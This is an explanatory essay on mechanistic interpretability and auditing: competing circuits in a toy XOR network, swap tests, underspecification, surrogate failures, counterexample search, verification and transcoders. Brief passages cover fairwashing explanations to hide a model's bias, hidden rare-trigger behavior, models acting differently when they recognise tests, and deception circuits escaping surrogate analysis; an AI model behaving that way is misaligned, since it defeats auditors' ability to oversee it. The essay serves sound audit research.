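Counting the explanations that pass a test doesn't show whether a harder test would eliminate them. *Which Circuit is it?*, a 2026 series of blog posts, applies several tests in turn to the circuits of one small XOR network. The network has two hidden layers and was trained on inputs with added noise. Its units have an S-shaped response that flattens out at extreme values. Each numbered candidate is a set of neurons, which the series at first represents by the circuit that keeps the most connections among them.

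Several candidate circuits gave the right answer on all four inputs. Many of them were not contained in one another, and most could lose some connections without making mistakes. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't single one out, because some had the same number of connections in different places.

When noise was added to the inputs, every candidate circuit sometimes disagreed with the network. Circuits 34 and 44 matched it best, but which was closer depended on the measure. Around the input (0, 0), circuit 44's raw output seemed to follow the network's more closely, but circuit 34 gave the same yes-or-no answer more often.

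**Unfamiliar inputs.** Inputs such as (0, 10), as mentioned earlier, didn't separate these two circuits either. This was as far as outputs could go.

The experimenters next tested the circuits by setting the values of individual neurons by hand. When they changed neurons inside the circuit by ordinary amounts, circuit 34's output followed the network's slightly better than circuit 44's did. The other three versions of the test were less useful. Most candidates passed when the changes inside the circuit were extreme, probably because the neurons' responses had flattened out. Both leading circuits passed when the experimenters made ordinary changes to neurons outside the circuit, which should not affect the output. Every candidate failed when those outside changes were extreme.

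That last failure is hard to interpret. It shows that the excluded neurons can affect the output, but only at values far from those they normally take. Someone explaining the network's ordinary behavior could reasonably ignore the failure, but it matters to anyone who plans to edit the network.

### Swapping the circuit and its surroundings

Méloux and colleagues suggested that anyone whose explanation leaves out part of a network should have to show that the omitted part doesn't matter. The series tests this by treating the circuit as one unit and the rest of the network as its surroundings. An experimenter runs the network on a "clean" input and on a "corrupted" one. She then repeats one of the runs while overwriting either the circuit or its surroundings with values from the other run, and checks whether the output matches the clean run's.

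| Property of the circuit | Input for the repeated run | Part overwritten | Result if the circuit has the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Corrupted | Circuit, with clean values | The clean output returns |
| Necessity | Clean | Circuit, with corrupted values | The clean output disappears |
| Completeness | Corrupted | Surroundings, with clean values | The clean output does not return |
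| Independence | Clean | Surroundings, with corrupted values | The clean output remains |

The sufficiency and independence tests both combine a clean circuit with corrupted surroundings. They can still give different results, because the part the experimenter doesn't overwrite keeps computing and can be affected by the part she does.

In the earlier example, units A and B both copy the input X, and the output is A OR B. With X = 1 as the clean input and X = 0 as the corrupted one, the circuit containing only A passes two of the four tests. It is sufficient, because setting A to 1 during the X = 0 run restores the output of 1. It is also independent, because setting B to 0 during the X = 1 run changes nothing. But it is neither necessary nor complete, because B can produce the output without A. Swapping the clean and corrupted inputs reverses all four results. Only the circuit with both units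 passes every test in both directions.

On the XOR network, several candidate circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity. Only Circuit 34 also had the highest scores for completeness and independence, which test what a circuit leaves out, so those two scores were the best evidence for it.

The experimenters then compared versions of circuit 34 that had the same neurons but different connections. All of them tied, as expected, because the swaps overwrite neurons and every version has the same ones. The series proposes studying the network's weights next. Another option is to overwrite only what passes along a single connection, as researchers already do in language models.

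### The same tests on a differently trained network

The experimenters repeated the output tests on a network trained with almost no noise, and the rankings changed. Circuit 44 now withstood noise better than circuit 47, but circuit 47 did better on unfamiliar inputs. Some circuits were more accurate than the whole network under certain noise.

A network trained on only four exact points can do almost anything between and beyond them. Its circuits then differ more in their outputs, but the differences come from regions where training imposed no constraint. The series suggests that output tests are more reliable for telling circuits apart when the network has learned the real rule closely, though it describes this as a pattern in a toy example that needs more research.

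Unusual inputs may well expose a wrong surrogate, but the surrogate that best matches the model on one kind of unusual input may not be the best match on another. An auditor using such inputs would need to decide which ones matter before looking at the scores.

### Whether the rivals are really different

A critic could say that these counts mostly come from counting nearly identical circuits separately. If thousands of circuits differ by a connection that hardly matters, a researcher who finds any one of them has found the mechanism. The two equivalent XOR formulas and the tied versions of circuit 34 support this view.

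*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, as they continued repeated sequences of rare or common words. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but connections found for one group of words also helped with the others, which suggests that the models handle them similarly. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most groups were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

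Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small networks to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another, and the tests correctly found two mechanisms. The null result for word frequency is therefore informative, though it doesn't rule out finer differences, such as between positions in a sentence.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with GPT-2 small, on the task of naming a recipient. He varied the choices an analyst must make, including the search method, the way of switching off connections and the measure of success. Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. He also turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. The most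 common statement, from 41% of the circuits, attributed the behavior to the model's early layers, and the next most common, from 28%, to late layers.

Those statements conflict. Mahale also measured whether the circuits behaved alike, and their agreement was barely above chance (0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement). He concludes that the circuits aren't one mechanism described in different words.

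The two studies are compatible because Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and changed the inputs, while Mahale changed the method. Mahale's circuits also gave different results from one another about 40% of the time. Two circuits that differ that often can't both match the network closely, so many of them must match it poorly. One of his four measures of success rejected almost nothing, and the other three rejected between 63% and 78% of the candidates. His results are good evidence that two competent analysts could write contradictory reports, but weaker evidence that a network has many equally good explanations.

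Sun and Toneva proposed a definition of interpretive equivalence that can be used to avoid counting duplicate explanations. It would count the two equivalent formulas for XOR as one explanation, but the exclusion and two-case versions as separate ones.

### Whether several circuits can all be real

A network might also contain several working circuits at once, in which case none of them is a false discovery. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that this is normal in language models. They searched GPT-2 for a circuit that names the recipient correctly when every other connection is set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit.

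| | First circuit | Second circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy running alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the rest of the network without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits shared only 96 connections, about 4% of the combined total. After 20 such searches, 11 connections appeared in every circuit. Earlier researchers had found backup components that take over when the main ones fail, but Chen and colleagues think their own circuits are always active. They also consider circuits in tiny networks a different kind of object from theirs, so they treat the work of Méloux and colleagues as a related but different finding.

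Their own figures give reason to doubt that the circuits are independent. Removing the first circuit leaves more than 90% of the second one's connections in place, yet the network then does no better than guessing. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or the second circuit can't work while the rest of the network is active. The search may also create circuits instead of finding them. It adjusts its selection from more than 30,000 connections until the selection performs the task, and Drori's work on pruning suggests that such a selection need not perform the task the way the original network does.

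Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, avoided part of this problem by choosing 12 neurons at a time in a language model and testing all 4,096 subsets. One question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The right answer is Scar, but overwriting the neurons with their values from a question about the main character made the model answer Simba.

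The full group was rarely necessary. In a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, four neurons were enough to change the answer to the *Lion King* question. Across three models and a range of similar questions, the full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of those, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only slightly preferred the right answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where its preference was strong. Yavuz chose the dividing line between slight and strong preferences after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a fresh test. If it holds, some apparent redundancy only shows that the model's answer was easy to change.

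He also found that the conclusion can depend on the choice of intervention. In a smaller model, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other countries had almost no effect. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so the model relied on them, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city.

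These studies partly answer the objection that ambiguity occurs only in toy networks, because researchers can find several circuits for one behavior in language models too. But they can't list every candidate circuit in a language model, so nobody knows whether the growth in candidates that Méloux and colleagues measured continues in these models or whether having to perform many tasks limits it.

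If several circuits really are active at once, each is a correct but incomplete description of the network, which could still mislead the auditor. Suppose the bank's engineers show her a circuit that reproduces every loan decision and doesn't use the postcode. The circuit could be real while another part of the network uses the postcode to reach mostly the same decisions. To check, she could ask them to run the network on an application, keep the circuit's values fixed, and replace all other values with those from a run where only the postcode is different. If the decision changes, the postcode has an effect that the circuit leaves out.

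## Where surrogates that agree on fresh data come apart

A surrogate that leaves out part of how a network works may still match its output on every input. The two ways of computing XOR, for instance, always agree. In other cases a difference in mechanism changes the output, but only on inputs missing from the auditor's six months of applications.

She might find such inputs because the bank's customers change or because she searches for them. The bank could also choose the surrogate, or alter the network, in a way that keeps her from noticing.

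### When the inputs change on their own

Two models can agree on all the data collected so far and still make very different predictions about what comes next. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a standard epidemic model. Each infected person passes the disease to β others per day while almost everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for D days on average. Early in the outbreak, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, so the early counts are enough to estimate that difference but not β or D separately.

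Suppose the rate is 0.2. An infection rate of 0.3 with 10 infectious days fits (0.3 − 1/10), and so does a rate of 0.7 with 2 infectious days (0.7 − 1/2). In this kind of model, the share of the population infected at the peak is

1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD.

R is 3 for the first pair of values and 1.4 for the second, so infections peak at 30% and 4.5% of the population. Another week of early data would fit both forecasts equally well, because they diverge only when the disease starts to run out of people to infect.

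D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image network, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, changing only the random seed. All 50 were about 75.9% accurate on new ImageNet photographs. They then tested the networks on ObjectNet, which shows many of the same kinds of object in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average share of photographs on which two of the networks disagreed, counting only the kinds of object that appear in both collections.

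| Networks | Disagreement on ImageNet | Disagreement on ObjectNet | Accuracy on ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ResNet-50s | 24.5% | 50.9% | 25.9% |
| 30 larger networks | 9.4% | 25.3% | 52.0% |

If an analyst used one ResNet-50 as a stand-in for another, its fidelity would fall from about 75% to 49% on the new photographs. Part of that drop only reflects the difficulty of the photographs, because two networks that both misclassify an image can choose different wrong answers. The larger networks agree more, but they all started from one pretrained network, which limited how much they could differ.

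Comparing accuracy avoids this difficulty. The accuracy of the 50 networks varied more than 20 times as much on heavily pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary photographs had no clear relation to accuracy on damaged images, so nobody could have used it to pick out the sturdier networks beforehand.

In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that the predictions of language models trained with different seeds converge faster and more reliably on frequent words than on rare ones. Ordinary text consists mostly of frequent words, so an average over it would understate how much two such models differ on rare words.

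### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested models that, unlike the networks above, were meant to describe another network. They trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent unclosed bracket. It does this with attention, comparing a list of numbers for the current position with a list for each earlier position and taking information mainly from the closest matches.

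The researchers made surrogates by compressing these lists. A surrogate that kept only four dimensions made nearly the same predictions as the network on new sequences whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training. On sequences with new patterns, the network was still almost perfect, but the surrogate's predictions often differed from the network's.

The compressed lists seemed to keep coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, and to lose finer distinctions. Knowing whether a depth is odd or even is enough to tell a bracket at depth 3 from one at depth 4, but not from one at depth 5. Friedman and colleagues derived the compression from 1,000 training sequences and think including unfamiliar sequences might have helped. They also warn that compression can still remove a feature that matters for unfamiliar inputs if it is too faint in the activations.

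Another surrogate failed in the opposite direction. It attended only to the best match, and it followed the network closely until the nesting became deeper than in training. On those deeper sequences, the network was about 75% accurate and the surrogate was slightly more accurate, so an analyst who relied on the surrogate would have overestimated the network's accuracy.

The team repeated the compression on transformers trained to predict the next character of Java programs. The surrogates matched the networks less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go, with the largest gaps when the next character belonged to a name used earlier in the program. For those characters, compressing one attention head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. More deeply nested Java caused no visible drop. Deeper nesting had mattered for the bracket sequences, so a researcher couldn't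 have assumed that the same changes would be risky in both tasks.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained networks to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid, and made the training data ambiguous on purpose. Every valid string was properly nested, and every invalid one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting. The training data contained no strings such as "())(", where the two rules give different answers because the numbers are equal but the order is wrong.

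All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings. On strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, some followed the nesting rule and others the counting rule. A small third group accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. That rule would have failed on half of the invalid strings in the ordinary data, so these networks must have been doing something else there. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early in training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. If so, the networks' answers on ordinary data would not have revealed the rule that determined their answers on unfamiliar strings.

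The researchers could often predict which rule a network would follow on unfamiliar strings by looking at its attention on ordinary ones. Networks with heads that tracked the nesting usually applied the nesting rule. But when the researchers disabled such heads, some types turned out to have been making the network less likely to follow that rule. This gives the predictive view some support, because an internal pattern was useful for forecasting even though the obvious account of what it did was wrong. It is also a warning, because the successful forecast would have made that account look right.

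A circuit extracted from a language model can stop matching the model when the wording of a task changes slightly. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made 32 variants of four simple tasks, for example by changing a sentence from active to passive. They extracted a circuit for each variant from models with up to 8 billion parameters, then tested it on a related variant. Both circuits worked on both variants in only 43 of 136 pairs. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in the other seven neither did.

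In one task, a prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one of the boxes. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions, where 1 means the circuit fully recovers the model's preference for the right answer. It scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. Testing the circuit on more prompts about the first object would not have revealed this difference.

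Testing on a wider range of prompts would reveal it, but building the circuit from a wider range creates a different problem. Rai and colleagues extracted one circuit from an equal mixture of addition problems and questions about boxes. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as circuits made for each task alone. The addition circuit alone scored −0.17 on boxes, so the tasks seem to rely on different mechanisms. Almost all of the mixed circuit's connections came from one or both of the separate circuits. Its high scores on both tasks didn't reveal that it combined two mechanisms.

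### Searching for a disagreement

An auditor who can submit her own inputs can search for ones on which the surrogate fails, instead of waiting for her inputs to change. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) built this search into the extraction in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*.

A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a hidden state after each. The surrogate is a finite automaton, which also reads one symbol at a time but has a limited number of states and a fixed rule for moving between them. Each state means either "accept" or "reject". The method relies on L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987, which learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of question. The first, called a membership query, is whether the network accepts a particular string. The second, called an equivalence query, is whether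 a proposed automaton always agrees with the network. If it doesn't, the answer includes a string on which they differ, called a counterexample.

Running the network on the string answers a membership query. Nobody has a practical way to answer an equivalence query exactly, so Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer with a second automaton.

1. L* asks the network about short strings to find out which beginnings need separate states. For instance, adding ")" to "(" gives a balanced string, but adding it to "((" doesn't. If the network accepts only the balanced one, the two beginnings can't share a state.
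2. Once the answers fit together, L* proposes the smallest automaton consistent with them.
3. A second program divides the network's hidden states into regions and treats each region as one state, which gives a rough automaton taken from the network's internals.
4. The program follows both automata in parallel until they conflict, then runs the strings involved through the network to see which automaton is wrong.
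5. If the proposed automaton is wrong, L* receives the string as a counterexample and returns to step 1. If the rough one is wrong, the program divides a region further and repeats step 4.
6. The procedure ends when the two automata agree or time runs out.

The hidden states only suggest where to look. The network's output decides every conflict, so each counterexample is a real disagreement.

The team compared this search with random sampling on two networks that had learned to recognize balanced parentheses mixed with letters. Both networks correctly classified all of the roughly 44,600 training strings. Each search had a 400-second limit, and random sampling tried up to 1,000 strings of each length.

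| | Guided search | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's agreement with network 1 on its training strings | 99.98% | 87.12% |
| Surrogate's agreement with network 2 on its training strings | 99.98% | 94.19% |
| Deepest nesting the surrogate handled, network 1 | 8 levels | 2 levels |
| Deepest nesting the surrogate handled, network 2 | 8 levels | 3 levels |

For network 1, the guided search found ten counterexamples, each within 11 seconds, while random sampling found two. Random sampling has difficulty because nearly every random string is unbalanced, and even a poor surrogate correctly rejects it. With 26 letters and two parentheses, for example, the chance that six random symbols spell "((()))" is 1 in 28⁶, or about one in 480 million.

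One of the ten counterexamples was an unbalanced string that the network accepted, so the search had also found a mistake in the network. A network trained on simple email addresses had more mistakes. It classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly, yet the search soon found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds.

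The search was much less successful at describing the email network. It produced a 134-state automaton whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance, then ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned. They also point out that agreement between the two automata in step 6 doesn't prove that either one matches the network.

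*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) extends L* to transformers. It reports small, faithful automata for transformers that had learned the intended language. It also reports that a common accuracy measure could give a perfect score to a transformer that had learned a different language.

### Proving agreement over a whole region

A search can miss a disagreement that exists. Formal verification can settle whether there is one in a chosen region of inputs. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that a test checks one input, while a verifier either proves that a property holds for every input in the region or returns a counterexample.

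This suits the auditor's tree because each of its nine leaves covers a range of incomes, debts and years in work, and gives one decision. A verifier could check for each leaf whether the network ever makes the other decision in that range, whatever the postcode. Nine proofs would establish that the postcode never changes a decision. If a proof failed, the counterexample would be an application on which the tree mispredicts the network's decision.

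Verifiers avoid checking inputs one at a time by calculating with ranges. Take networks A and B, the pair that each triple a positive number, and let x be anything from 1 to 2. Each output then lies between 3 and 6, and someone who knew only those ranges could conclude only that the outputs differ by at most 3. The verifier does better by keeping each value as a formula in x:

A − B = (x + 2x) − (1.5x + 1.5x) = 0.

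The verifier has now proved that the networks agree at every point in the range. The proof is exact because every unit stays on. If a unit could be on for some inputs and off for others, the verifier would have to use a looser bound or divide the range and try again.

In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) use formulas like these to track the difference between two networks layer by layer. They study two kinds of equivalence, one requiring the outputs to stay within a tolerance ε of each other and the other requiring both networks to choose the same class. They prove that checking the second is coNP-complete for ReLU networks, as others had shown for the first. An algorithm that efficiently solved every case of either problem would prove that P equals NP, which is still an open question.

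Many specific cases are manageable, especially when one network is a trimmed version of the other. On trimmed networks for classifying particle collisions at CERN, Teuber and colleagues' tool was typically over 300 times as fast as a leading general verifier. Tracking the differences between two networks sped up proofs that their outputs stay within a tolerance of each other. It didn't help to prove that the networks always choose the same class, which an auditor of loan decisions would need to know. The team therefore proposed a related property that accounts for a network's confidence in its classification, and their tool certified over four times as many cases of it as the general verifier did.

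Researchers can certify circuits in a similar way. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, join a circuit to a copy of the full network so that both receive the same input, then use a verifier to check whether their outputs can differ by more than a set amount. They can also let the units outside the circuit take any values that inputs from a chosen region could produce, and check whether the circuit still works. In their experiments, circuits chosen by sampling could fail after extremely small changes to the input.

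These methods work on networks far smaller than a modern language model. Hadad and colleagues used image networks that are standard in verification research. The 2026 work on scaling uses developers' techniques for splitting large models across many processors, which may allow the methods to work on larger networks. But an equivalence proof compares only the networks' outputs, however much computing power is available. The proof for networks A and B is complete even though they divide the work between their units differently.

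### When someone chooses what the auditor sees

In the examples so far, nobody wanted the surrogate to mislead, but a bank may prefer a tree that makes its network look fair. In the earlier example, the network approved only people who had a high income and lived in a rich district, and a tree that used income alone matched it on 99% of ordinary decisions. If the bank published that tree, the auditor could test it on new applicants and find that it matched the network as often as the bank claimed.

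The sampling bound would hold here too. The mistake would be to infer from the tree's features which features the network uses.

In *Fairwashing* (2019), Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues named this practice and showed on real datasets that it is feasible. Their program searched for rule lists that scored well on both fairness and fidelity to an unfair model. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) found that such surrogates keep their fidelity on fresh data and can transfer to other models. An auditor who treats predictive stability as a sign of honesty will therefore miss them.

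In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) studied experts in the relevant field and found that high-fidelity explanations could mislead them into trusting a biased model.

The auditor can partly protect herself by studying the errors instead of only counting them. In the ordinary group of 1,000 applicants, the income tree makes ten mistakes, all on people in poor districts whom the network refused. Half of all the applicants live in poor districts, so if the mistakes had nothing to do with district, the chance that all ten would fall there would be about one in a thousand. She can see this pattern in a list of the ten applicants, but not in the 99% fidelity score. With a more faithful tree, she would need a larger sample to collect enough mistakes.

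Someone can also alter the network and leave the explanation method unchanged. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) studies methods that score each part of an input by how strongly the output responds to it. Realistic inputs fill only a thin slice of the space of possible inputs. Most arrangements of pixels, for example, don't look like a photograph. Training determines what a network does within the slice but does little to constrain how its output changes in directions that lead out of it, and these methods are sensitive to those changes.

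The team proved that for any classifier and any chosen target explanation, there is another classifier that gives the same outputs on all realistic data but whose explanations come close to the target. If realistic inputs vary in d out of D directions, the average squared error between the explanation and the target is at most d/D, where 1 is the largest possible error. With 30 out of 3,000 directions, this limit is 1%.

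In experiments on image classifiers, researchers altered networks so that their explanations would resemble a picture of the number 42. The explanations had a similarity of about 0.8 to the picture, where 1 is a perfect copy. Accuracy changed by about 0.2%, and the mean squared error between the original and altered networks' outputs was about 0.001. In a simplified loan example, a model relied mainly on gender, but its explanations pointed to the applicant's finances.

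As a partial remedy, Anders and colleagues also proposed keeping only the part of an explanation that concerns realistic changes to the input. The original and altered networks behave alike under those changes, so the corrected explanations largely agree, and they proved much harder to manipulate. But someone has to estimate which changes are realistic, and for one collection of small photographs that took 48 hours on four graphics processors. The correction also limits what an auditor can learn. If postcode always follows income in the real data, changing one without the other is unrealistic, so she can't tell from the corrected explanation which of them the network uses.

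A network can have behavior that appears only in response to a rare trigger, and random sampling will almost certainly miss that trigger. Fresh tests can also mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognizes them as tests.

### Choosing the test inputs

An auditor who expects ordinary change can list what might change, such as a new region, a new kind of loan or a recession, and test the surrogate on each separately. D'Amour and colleagues call such checks stress tests. Theirs include comparing results across groups, testing on a new population, and changing one detail of an input while keeping the rest the same. As with the candidate circuits for XOR, she should settle the list before she sees any results.

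A list of changes covers only those someone thought of, so a deliberate search for counterexamples is worthwhile wherever a single failure would be serious. The auditor should report how she searched and for how long. Finding no counterexample is weak evidence after 1,000 random strings, but much stronger after a guided search that had easily found errors in similar networks. For a small network, she could ask for a proof that no counterexample exists within the range of applications the bank accepts.

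If the bank has an interest in the result, the auditor should extract her own surrogate and keep her test applications private until the bank can no longer change the network. She needs realistic inputs to see how the network treats actual customers, and unrealistic ones because only unusual combinations can separate features that normally go together. An odd result on the unrealistic inputs is a reason to investigate further, since it could reflect a feature the network really uses or just behavior that training didn't settle for such inputs.

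Testing on new inputs cannot reveal a difference between two surrogates if that difference never affects the output. Hadad and colleagues describe a tiny network with two inputs and six units, whose output is the XOR of all six. Most of the units cancel out, and the output always equals the second input. One circuit keeps a single unit, which copies the second input. Another keeps two different units, one that copies the first input and one that computes the XOR of both inputs. The XOR of these two units is also the second input. Both circuits match the network's output on every possible input, but neither contains all the steps that the network performs.

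*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) applies the same point to safety. If researchers find no circuit for deception in a surrogate, they can't conclude that the original model has none, because the two may compute the same output differently. The review suggests looking for a theorem that limits how much a surrogate's internal computation can differ from the model's when the surrogate reconstructs the model's activations to a given accuracy. Such a theorem would need further assumptions, because networks A and B have identical activations on every input and still use them differently.

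## Whether replacement models of language models follow the same steps

A language model has too many parts for anyone to list its circuits or prove that a surrogate always matches it. Researchers who want to know how a language model reaches an answer often train transcoders and build a replacement model from them. They train the replacement to reproduce what the layers compute along the way as well as the final answer, so it has to match more of the original than the auditor's tree does. In small networks whose steps are known, this training sometimes fails to make the replacement follow the original's steps.

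### Training a transcoder

Besides attention heads, transformer layers contain MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which process the information at each token separately. The neurons in an MLP are hard to interpret because each one tends to respond to many unrelated things. To try to get around this, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda replaced an MLP with a transcoder in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). A transcoder is much wider than the MLP, but only a few of its units, called features, are active at a time.

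A per-layer transcoder stands in for a single MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Ameisen and colleagues use the cross-layer kind and train all the layers together to minimize

reconstruction error + λ × sparsity penalty,

reconstruction error = sum over layers of ‖predicted MLP output − actual MLP output‖²,

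sparsity penalty = sum over features of tanh(c · ‖w‖ · a).

Here a is how active a feature is, ‖w‖ is the combined size of its output weights, and the researchers choose λ and c. Since tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1, the penalty is roughly a count of the active features. The first term rewards a transcoder for matching every MLP's output, and the second for using few features to do it. Neither term measures whether one feature causes another in the same way as in the original model.

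The team trained cross-layer transcoders for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest for the small model had 10 million features, with about 88 active on an average token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active at a time, and an error of 21.7%.

### From a transcoder to a circuit

The replacement model is the original model with the transcoder in place of its MLPs. For the 18-layer model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts where the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

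To study a single prompt, the researchers run the original model and record its attention patterns and the factors it uses to rescale activations. They hold these fixed in the replacement model and add error terms that make it match the original exactly on this prompt. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that these terms make up for whatever the transcoder failed to capture. The match would be just as exact with a useless transcoder, so it is not evidence that the features are right.

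With everything else fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. Each feature's contribution is its activation multiplied by a fixed weight. The researchers draw these contributions as a graph and remove the parts that have little influence on the answer. The pruned graph is the circuit for that prompt, and it typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and explains about 20% less of the behavior.

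For example, Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. On one path, features that respond to a 6 and a 9 in the ones column promote answers ending in 5, and on the other, features estimate that the sum is around 92. Together they favor 95. To test this, the researchers reversed the features for the final 6 in the original model, and its answer changed to 98. This fits the graph, because the tens digit stayed the same and the last digit became that of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for the final 9 should then have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

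More systematic tests also gave mixed results. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When the team disturbed the original and replacement models in the same way, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. Ameisen and colleagues warn that the way they set up their intervention tests makes direct links in a graph almost certain to pass, so only predictions about indirect effects, such as one feature influencing another through a third, could easily fail.

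Some steps are missing from the graphs. Because the researchers hold attention fixed, a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer, "B", to a feature that marks the correct option, but didn't show how the model had worked out that 1945 was correct.

Some researchers treat matching outputs as enough to trust a replacement model's circuits. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced 32 MLPs in an image generator with transcoders and compared pictures made from the same prompts. The pictures had the same composition and differed mainly in fine details, and the paper concluded that the transcoders were "sufficiently faithful for circuit analysis". *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) found no circuit of a certain type in a small language model. The paper ruled out a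 poor replacement model as the reason because the replacement agreed with the original's top prediction 98.7% of the time. Agreement that high does show that the replacement reproduces the original's predictions well, but it could still compute them through different steps.

### A transcoder that memorizes

Olah built a toy example in which a transcoder goes wrong. The original network returns the absolute value of each of its inputs, using two ReLU units per input:

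|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

A transcoder trained on random inputs found these units easily. Olah then changed the training data so that about 5% of it was a single repeated point, p, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder developed a feature specifically for p. With simple numbers for its weights, the feature computes

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

and adds the result to each of the first three outputs. At p this gives 3 − 2 = 1, which is correct. The feature stays off unless all three inputs are positive and add up to more than 2, so it rarely affects anything else. The transcoder's ordinary features for those three inputs had shifted so that they no longer responded to p.

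The transcoder had memorized p, whereas the network treats p like any other input. The sparsity penalty favored this because p then needed one active feature instead of three. Olah found that features that memorize an input appeared when the amount of repetition times the penalty strength was high enough.

His remedy uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For example, it gives an estimate of how much each output would change if the first input fell from 1 to 0.9.

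| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models at p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Network after the change | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Memorizing feature after the change | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In the network, each output depends only on its own input. The memorizing feature makes all three outputs depend on all three inputs, so six of the nine entries in this part of the replacement model's Jacobian are 1 when they should be 0. Olah added a penalty for the squared difference between the Jacobians of the network and the replacement model. Calculating every entry would take a lot of computation in practice, so he estimated the difference by comparing how the two models respond to changes in random directions. The memorizing feature disappeared, although some ordinary features remained slightly wrong.

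Olah calls the work preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in it. He points out that a transcoder could match the Jacobian artificially by using features with large weights that are barely active, since these change the Jacobian a lot while adding little to the sparsity penalty. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If a model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also serve other concepts, its Jacobian will contain small side effects that a good explanation should leave out.

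A more basic limit is that a layer's Jacobian depends only on the function the layer computes, like the input gradients that don't distinguish networks A and B. Jacobian matching therefore tests behavior more strictly but doesn't test the steps directly. It worked in Olah's example because the memorizing feature gives wrong outputs near p, on inputs that were rare in the training data. Someone who judges a surrogate by its predictions on unusual inputs could count this as support for their view.

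*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) measured how closely the Jacobians match in real language models. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Nearly all of that similarity came from features that closely copied single neurons of the MLP. The other features scored about 0.05 on their own.

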